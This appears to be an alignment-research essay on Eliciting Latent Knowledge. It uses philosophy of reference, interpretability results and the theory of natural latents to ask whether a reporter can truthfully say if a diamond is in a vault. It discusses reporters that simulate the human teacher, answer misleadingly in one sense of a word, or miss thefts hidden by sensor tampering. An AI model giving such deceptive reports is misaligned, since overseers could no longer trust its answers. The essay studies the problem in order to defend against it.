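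People also differ in how they categorise the same case. Hampton, Estes and Simmons (2007), in *Metamorphosis*, asked people about animals whose appearance and behaviour had changed, either through a mutation or through growing up. Individuals differed systematically in whether they thought the animal still belonged to its old category. Edouard Machery and colleagues gave people in ten countries two stories, one about lemons that became like oranges after an explosion and one about a liquid just like water but with a different chemistry. Indians and Indonesians gave hidden nature more weight than Americans did in the lemon story, and less in the water story. So a reporter can't use the same w for every kind, even if it sets w separately for each nationality.

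It would have to learn the weights, and ordinary training would not teach them. A mined diamond has D = A = 1, so it scores 1 whatever w is, and an empty pedestal scores 0. Only objects with the structure of a diamond but not the appearance, or the reverse, give information about w, and these will be rare in a reporter's easy training scenes. Such training does not determine w for much the same reason that it fails to separate the direct translator from the human simulator.

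However, people can judge a case once they are told the hidden facts, whereas nobody can correctly label a theft that nobody can detect. The people who read about modified salmon, for example, did not need to sequence any genes. Developers could therefore ask the owner in advance whether a stone with the same look but another structure would count, and for what purposes. They would have to word the question carefully, since the experiments suggest that one sentence about what is "immaterial" might change the answer. And if the AI's model contained no familiar description of structure, developers would again face the problem of translation before they could describe the case.

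A reporter could also avoid choosing a weight for each sense of "diamond" by stating both facts, for example that the stone looks like a diamond but is silicon carbide. When structure and appearance agree, as they nearly always do, a plain "yes" or "no" would be enough. Stating only one of the facts could mislead. If a thief had left a perfect fake, a dishonest AI could say that there is a sense in which a diamond is on the pedestal, and many of the people in the experiments would agree. But the owner wanted to know whether a particular stone was still there, and neither sense of "diamond" answers that.

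### Does ordinary usage settle anything?

Many philosophers would object that these experiments show what people say, not what their words refer to, since people can be wrong about their own language. Genoveva Martí (2023) points out that experimental philosophers seek people's first reactions rather than their considered opinions, and questions what use philosophers can make of them. Tobia and colleagues consider whether "water" is like "ribosome", a word about which few people would trust a passer-by. They regard their graduate students as a partial reply, because these students answered much as everyone else did. But about two thirds of those students were in economics, political science or sociology, so their answers will not persuade anyone who thinks that ordinary speakers defer to biologists about salmon.

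In *Testing the Reference of Biological Kind Terms*, Devitt and Porter (2021) accept part of the objection. They reject asking people what a word refers to, and prefer to have people use the word and see what they apply it to. With this method they still found both descriptive and causal-historical elements in how a biological kind term gets its reference. They conclude that no single theory fits all such terms. Some are probably descriptive, some causal-historical, some ambiguous and some a hybrid. They also suggest that "water" may be ambiguous only for chemists, who use it one way in the laboratory and another at home.

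For ELK, the better reply is that the reporter's task is to tell people what they want to know. Suppose philosophers proved that "water" refers only to H₂O, and a town official asked whether there was water in an unfenced pool full of the Twin Earth liquid. "No" would be true, but the official would not learn that a child could drown in the pool. A chemist who asked the same question about a beaker of the liquid might ruin an experiment by acting on a "yes". The reporter needs to know why each of them is asking, and a correct theory of reference would not supply that.

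Reference still matters, because people often want to know about the things their words refer to. Someone choosing an engagement ring may want a real diamond, by whatever standard gem experts apply, and would be annoyed by an answer based on their own vague idea of one. This questioner wants to defer to the experts, so the reporter has to follow them.

People may also depend on hidden structure that their concepts leave out. *Methodological Encounters with the Phenomenal Kind* makes this point about water. Someone who sees one glass of water dissolve sugar expects the next glass to do the same, and water's chemistry makes that expectation reliable even if the person has never wondered why water behaves as it does. Similarly, an owner who thinks of diamonds only as glittering stones might still plan to grind one into powder for polishing other diamonds. If the stone is actually silicon carbide,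 it is too soft for that. When the owner asks whether the stone is a diamond, a reporter that considered only the owner's concept would answer "yes", and one that also considered the plan would answer "no".

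## Can either picture tell a good translation from a bad one?

A standard for correct answers is useful in ELK only if it rules out wrong reporters. On the latent-variable view, "diamond" gets its meaning from its role in the human model, which suggests a test in which one finds the part of the predictor's state that plays the same role and reads the answer from it. But many parts of the state will pass this test, and most of them have nothing to do with diamonds.

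### Newman's problem

Bertrand Russell argued in 1927 that we know only the structure of the world beyond our own experience, that is, the pattern of relations among things but not what the things or relations are. A year later the mathematician Max Newman replied that this would be almost no knowledge at all. Suppose someone tells you that there are four unseen things, and some relation that links the first to the second, the second to the third and the third to the fourth. A teacup, a van, a song and the planet Neptune fit this description, because in logic any set of ordered pairs is a relation, including the set teacup–van, van–song and song–Neptune. Any other four things would fit too, so you have learned only that the world contains at least four things.

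Descriptivism has the same problem if it covers every word at once, as Chalmers points out in *Reference Magnets and the Grounds of Intentionality*. Suppose "diamond" refers to whatever fits a description, and every word in that description refers to whatever fits some further description. We could then replace all these words with "something" and keep only logical words such as "and" and "not". What remains is true as long as the world has enough things in it, and there are countless ways of making it true. Chalmers concludes that something besides people's beliefs must help fix what at least a few words refer to, which the strict latent-variable view does not allow.

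Lutz (2017), in *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!*, allows a more charitable reading of Russell, on which we might know the particular structure of the world's own relations. That knowledge would be far from trivial, but we still wouldn't know which object was which. This isn't enough for the vault's owner, who may need to know which of two stones is on the pedestal.

A defender of matching can reply that in ELK the search does not start from nothing. The human and the predictor share the camera footage, so "the camera shows a diamond" already has a fixed meaning, and only the hidden variables need a match. This helps less than one might hope. In the simple net with two variables, a theft happens one night in ten, and the thief leaves a fake one time in ten. Over 1,000 nights we should expect:

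| | Camera shows a diamond | Camera shows an empty pedestal |
|---|---|---|
| Theft | 10 nights | 90 nights |
| No theft | 900 nights | 0 nights |

Suppose a variable V is on whenever the pedestal looks empty, and also on 10 nights picked at random from the 910 that show a diamond. V fits the table exactly, because it is on for 100 nights in 1,000 and the camera shows a diamond on 10 of those. Nobody could tell V from "theft" by its relation to the footage. Yet when a thief leaves a fake, the chance that V is on is only 10 in 910, or about 1 per cent.

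The Alignment Research Center's prize results describe a reporter that picks a random story that fits the footage, and V works the same way. Adding sensors does not expose such a reporter, because it can pick a story that fits all their readings.

### Shuffling what the words refer to

Putnam made a related argument about whole languages. In *The Limits of Realism*, Button (2013) explains it by imagining that someone lays out all the objects in the world with their labels, then moves the objects around but leaves the labels where they are. Exactly the same sentences are true as before.

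A world of four objects is enough to show this: a diamond, a glass copy of it, a vault and a van. The diamond is in the vault and the copy is in the van. The owner, who calls the diamond "the Star", accepts four sentences:

- The Star is a diamond.
- The Star is in the vault.
- The copy is not a diamond.
- The copy is in the van.

| Expression | What it refers to, as intended | What it refers to after a shuffle |
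|---|---|---|
| "the Star" | the diamond | the van |
| "the copy" | the glass copy | the diamond |
| "the vault" | the vault | the glass copy |
| "the van" | the van | the vault |
| "is a diamond" | true of the diamond only | true of the van only |
| "is in" | links diamond to vault, and glass copy to van | links van to glass copy, and diamond to vault |

All four sentences are true in both columns. After the shuffle, "the Star is in the vault" means that a certain relation links the van to the glass copy. The sentence is true because "is in" now stands for that relation. There are 24 ways to arrange four objects, so 24 assignments make every accepted sentence true, and 23 of them are wrong.

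Sentences can stay true even when their words refer to the wrong kind of thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Challenges to Metaphysical Realism* uses three sentences about sprinters: Bolt is Jamaican, Powell is Jamaican and Gatlin is not. All three are still true if "Bolt" refers to the number 3, "Powell" to 5 and "Gatlin" to 4, and "is Jamaican" is true of only the odd numbers.

More important for ELK, a new assignment can also make false beliefs true. Suppose a thief swaps the two stones and the owner doesn't notice. The owner still accepts all four sentences, though the Star is now in the van and the copy is in the vault. But if "the Star" refers to the piece of glass, "the copy" refers to the diamond, and "is a diamond" is true only of the glass, then every sentence is true again, even though "vault", "van" and "is in" keep their usual meanings. On this reading, the owner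 has made no mistake, despite having lost the diamond. More generally, Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem implies that any consistent set of sentences in standard logic is true on some interpretation.

Putnam argued that considering what would be true in other circumstances doesn't rule out the wrong assignments. He invented two categories, cats* and mats*. In the actual world, cats* are cherries and mats* are trees, but he defined them so that "a cat is on a mat" and "a cat* is on a mat*" have the same truth value in every possible situation. Button reports the philosopher Vann McGee's reply that a name should refer to the same object in every situation where the object exists. This rules out many wrong assignments. In training, though, someone would have to check that "the Star" kept referring to one object from scene to scene, and the owner wanted the reporter to do that job.

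### A reporter that makes its teacher right

ELK would remain unsolved even if developers could guarantee that their reporters never lie. Suppose each reporter has a dictionary that links human words to parts of the predictor's state, and it faithfully reports what the state implies under that dictionary. Training still has to select the dictionary, and the only feedback comes from the human teacher. When two people learn each other's languages, either can object to a bad translation, but the predictor gives no such feedback. Training will therefore favour whichever dictionary makes the teacher's answers true. If the teacher makes mistakes, a dictionary under which the mistaken answers are true will score better than the right one.

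A reporter could even construct a new dictionary for each scene. It would first work out what the teacher would say, then search for an interpretation of the predictor's state that makes those answers true. If the teacher's answers are consistent and the state is large enough, such an interpretation will exist. The reporter would then give the same answers as a human simulator, although each answer would be true under the dictionary constructed for that scene.

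Developers could require one dictionary for all scenes and prefer short ones. Most random shuffles would then fail, because a link between "diamond" and some unrelated part of the state would break down in some scene. But at least one bad dictionary is short, never changes and gives the right answer in every easy scene. It translates "the diamond is on the pedestal" as the predictor's variable for whether the camera shows a diamond there. After a theft hidden by a perfect fake, a reporter using this dictionary outputs "yes", which is true under the dictionary even though the diamond is gone.

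### Causation and "just more theory"

Externalists can reject these dictionaries because people learned and used the word "diamond" in contact with diamonds, so it refers to diamonds and not to vans or pictures. Putnam dismissed this reply as just more theory. We could add a fifth sentence to the owner's four: "Diamonds cause people to say 'diamond'." But if "diamond" can refer to vans, then "cause" can refer to some relation between vans and people who say "diamond". The new sentence would also be true after the shuffle, so it wouldn't rule the shuffle out.

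Devitt (1997), in *On Determining Reference*, answers that the sentence about causation was never meant to fix the reference of "diamond". Causation itself fixes it, and would do so even if nobody had a word for causation. David Lewis and others gave the same reply. Devitt thinks Putnam never really addressed it and only repeated the original dismissal.

Devitt came to think, however, that the reply was incomplete. "Cat" is causally linked to cats, but it is also linked to dogs in roundabout ways, since causal links are everywhere. One could call one of these roundabout relations "reference*" and ask why reference matters more. Devitt's answer is that reference helps explain what people do. A woman sees a cat called Nana, thinks "I love that cat" and strokes her. She does so partly because her thought is about a cat, and interpreting it as a thought about dogs would not explain the stroking.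 Similarly, an owner who wants the Star opens the vault and reaches for a stone, which would make no sense if "the Star" referred to a van.

Putnam also objected that people's interests determine which of an event's many conditions counts as its cause. Devitt accepts that this may be so, and admits he has no account of what in nature marks out the right causal relation. But psychology, economics and history also rely on causal explanations, so the objection would count against them too. The qua problem also remains, since Devitt doubts that a word's causal history alone can settle whether "Nana" names the cat or only a temporal part of her.

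Devitt's answer seems right as a claim about reference, but Putnam's retort still raises a problem for training. A reporter learns from labelled answers, and for a system that learns only from sentences, a sentence about causation is just more theory to interpret. If developers add the label "a diamond caused this picture", training can still favour a dictionary on which that sentence means "this picture looks the way a diamond would make it look".

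Developers would have to study directly what causes the predictor's internal states. For example, they could have the vault move the diamond while a recording plays to the camera, and see which parts of the predictor's state change with the diamond and which change with the recording. They could also note when each internal variable first appeared during training and what it responded to then, much as Kripke traces a name back to its first use. Both methods would help distinguish variables that track the diamond from those that track its image in scenes people can stage, but they would not show what a variable tracks during an attack nobody has thought of.

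### Matching variables inside real networks

Researchers already intervene on the internal states of neural networks to find out which variables they use. They propose a simple algorithm for a task and look for a map between its variables and the network's state. Then they change the part of the state that supposedly holds one variable and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that under fairly mild assumptions, any network matches any algorithm if the map can be arbitrarily complicated. This is much the same problem that Newman found in Russell's theory.

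They also tested this on language models from the Pythia family, which have between 31 million and 410 million parameters. The models read sentences that name two people, one of whom gives something to the other, and had to name the recipient. The proposed algorithm had one inner variable, which recorded whether the giver was named first or second. To test a map, the researchers replaced the part of the model's state that was supposed to hold this variable with the same part of its state from another sentence.

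| Model | Can it do the task? | How well does the algorithm match it under a complex map? |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia models of all sizes, before any training | No | 100% |
| Pythia with 410 million parameters, during training | Only from about step 3,000 | Close to 100% throughout |
| A small network for comparing inputs, before training | No | Over 80% |

An untrained network has random weights and has learned nothing about givers and recipients, so a perfect match is no evidence that a network has the concept. The theorem proves only that a suitable map exists, not that anyone could learn it from limited data, but the researchers did learn such maps in these experiments and tested them on new examples. The method did not find a good match for one other algorithm on the small network, where the score stayed at about 50 per cent, apparently because the map was not powerful enough.

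Simpler maps were more informative. A linear map, which can only rotate or reflect the state and then pick out part of it, came close to a perfect match only as the 410-million-parameter model learned the task. But there is evidence that networks store some concepts in ways that no linear map can find, and Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex a map to allow. This is a problem for ELK because an honest translation from physics into human terms may be very long, so a limit on complexity strict enough to exclude the false matches might also exclude the direct translator.

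Pythia models are far smaller than the leading models of 2026, but the theorem does not depend on a network being small, and a larger network has more room for the algorithm's variables. People can also find mismatches without looking inside a model. For example, some language models classify several vegetables as fruit and things from other categories as weapons.

### Latents that different models must share

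Shuffled dictionaries are possible, yet people manage to understand one another. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, take this as evidence that different minds often arrive at the same concepts, and ask when they can be sure of it. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different latent variables. Alice's latent variable Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

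- **Mediation.** Given Λ, the two observations are independent, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
- **Redundancy.** Either observation alone is enough to work out Λ, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

Suppose someone tosses a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times. A high share of heads in the first 500 tosses suggests there will be many heads in the second 500, but only because it is evidence about the bias. Someone who already knew the bias would learn nothing about the second half from the first, so the bias satisfies mediation. It also comes close to satisfying redundancy, because each half alone gives a good estimate of it. If the coin lands heads 70 per cent of the time, the standard error for 500 tosses is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500), or about 0.02, so about 95 per cent of such estimates will be within 4 percentage points of the true value.

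Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Alice's variable Λ is a natural latent, it is a function of Bob's latent variable, as long as Bob's variable also makes the observations independent. Bob's variable must then contain all the information that the observations share. Each observation reveals Λ, so the shared information includes Λ, and Bob's variable must determine it. Bob might describe the coin by its shape and weight and have no word for bias, but his description would still determine the bias.

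They also prove that only natural latents come with this guarantee. Bob could use X₁ as his latent variable, because once X₁ is known, it has no remaining uncertainty that could depend on X₂. For Λ to be a function of any variable Bob might choose, it must therefore be a function of X₁ and, for the same reason, of X₂.

If the theorem's conditions hold only approximately, its conclusion still holds approximately. In one of Wentworth and Lorell's examples, someone tosses a coin in two batches of 1,000, and its bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Someone who knows only the second batch has on average 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often in the first, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair toss. It follows that someone who knows only the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the same question.

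*Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics*, an earlier essay by the same researchers, applies natural latents to words. It starts from the fact that children can learn a word from a few examples. If a word could stand for any yes-or-no function of a million-bit image, a child would need about 2^1,000,000 bits of information to pick out the right one. So there must be far fewer candidates, and children probably find most of them before they hear the words. This partly answers Putnam, since a child who has noticed cats will not consider most of the shuffled meanings of "cat".

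The essay describes a small test in which a program sorted about 150 irises into clusters by four measurements. The program ran twice from different starting points and found nearly the same categories. Knowing a flower's cluster in one run reduced the uncertainty about its cluster in the other from 1.57 bits to 0.22 bits. But both runs used the same four measurements, so the test does not show that minds with very different senses would agree.

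### Where the guarantee stops

The theorem assumes that both agents make the same predictions about the chosen observations, though they may disagree about everything else. In the hard cases of ELK, their predictions about those observations differ. In Christiano and colleagues' example of tampering through a memory location, people expect the diamond to look safe 2 per cent of the time and the predictor expects it half the time, so the theorem does not apply to such plans. According to the essay on semantics, its authors don't yet know how to handle predictions that only nearly agree, and the first approach they tried failed.

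Applying the theorem only to ordinary nights, when people and the predictor expect the same footage, doesn't rule out V. The two conditions concern only how a latent variable relates to the observations, and V relates to the footage exactly as "theft" does. If "theft" meets them to within some error, V meets them to within the same error. The two variables agree on about 98 per cent of nights, but V misses nearly all the thefts with fakes and flags about as many innocent nights. As the theorem implies, V and "theft" are almost the same variable, but the owner most needs a warning on the nights when they differ.

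A small average error does not rule this out. For a yes-or-no question, an average uncertainty of 0.12 bits could mean complete uncertainty in 12 per cent of cases and none in the rest. If redundancy held exactly, V could not differ from "theft". But then every theft would be visible in each observation, so the owner would not need a reporter.

The best way around this is to choose observations other than pictures. The essay assumes that different minds share a sense of which things are close together in space and time. X₁ could then be the state of the space above the pedestal at midnight, and X₂ its state an hour later. On ordinary nights, the presence or absence of a diamond accounts for much of what the two states have in common, and it can be determined from either one. A translator that used this latent variable would report on the diamond itself rather than the picture of it. But it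 would first have to find the part of the predictor's state that represents that space, and the essay acknowledges big gaps in its sketch of how physical objects would fit into the theory.

### Is a shared latent a real kind?

Natural latents have much in common with what externalists call natural kinds. A diamond's carbon lattice explains why its hardness, density and brilliance occur together, as a mediating variable should, and any of several tests can reveal the lattice. A latent variable that recurs across many models is therefore good evidence of a real kind, though being a natural latent is not the same as being a real kind.

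In 1750, Oscar₁ on Earth and Oscar₂ on Twin Earth expect the same experiences of the liquid that each calls "water", and the same natural latent could explain those experiences. By Wentworth and Lorell's theorem, each man's variable would then translate perfectly into the other's. But under Putnam's same-nature rule, their words refer to different liquids, and the natural latent doesn't capture that difference.

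Natural latents also depend on which observations one chooses. If a perfect fake differed from a diamond in only one measurable respect, someone who ignored that measurement could not tell them apart, so the distinction would fail the redundancy condition. For an externalist, the fake is still not a diamond. With a wider range of tests, the diamond's lattice would probably qualify as a natural latent, so the reporter would need to know which tests matter.

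Many useful concepts may not be natural latents. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (June 2026) lists examples for testing the mathematics, including balls in general, one particular ball called Bluey, dogs, monogamy and consciousness. It reports no results yet. One commenter doubts that "chair" would pass, because what unites rocking chairs, stools and aeroplane seats is that they suit one person sitting down. Another proposes adding "honesty", and worries that the concept might make sense only between agents of similar ability. People would want an AI to understand both words even if neither concept were a natural latent.

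David Lewis proposed that reference favours natural properties. Where several candidates fit people's beliefs equally well, a word refers to the most natural one, so "gold" refers to the element and not to the combined category of gold and fool's gold. This would exclude most shuffled assignments, and natural latents might provide a way to measure naturalness. Chalmers objects that naturalness matters a great deal for "mass" but very little for "Canberra", and the difference seems to come from what speakers intend. If naturalness could override those intentions, "Europe" might refer to a rectangular region that nobody calls Europe.

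Chalmers is more sympathetic to using naturalness only to break ties, in which case the reporter would still have to find out what people intend. That matters for a word like "robbery". A thief and the owner's courier might carry the diamond out of the vault along the same path, moving its atoms in exactly the same way. A reporter that replaced every human word with the nearest physical regularity would have to give both events the same description.
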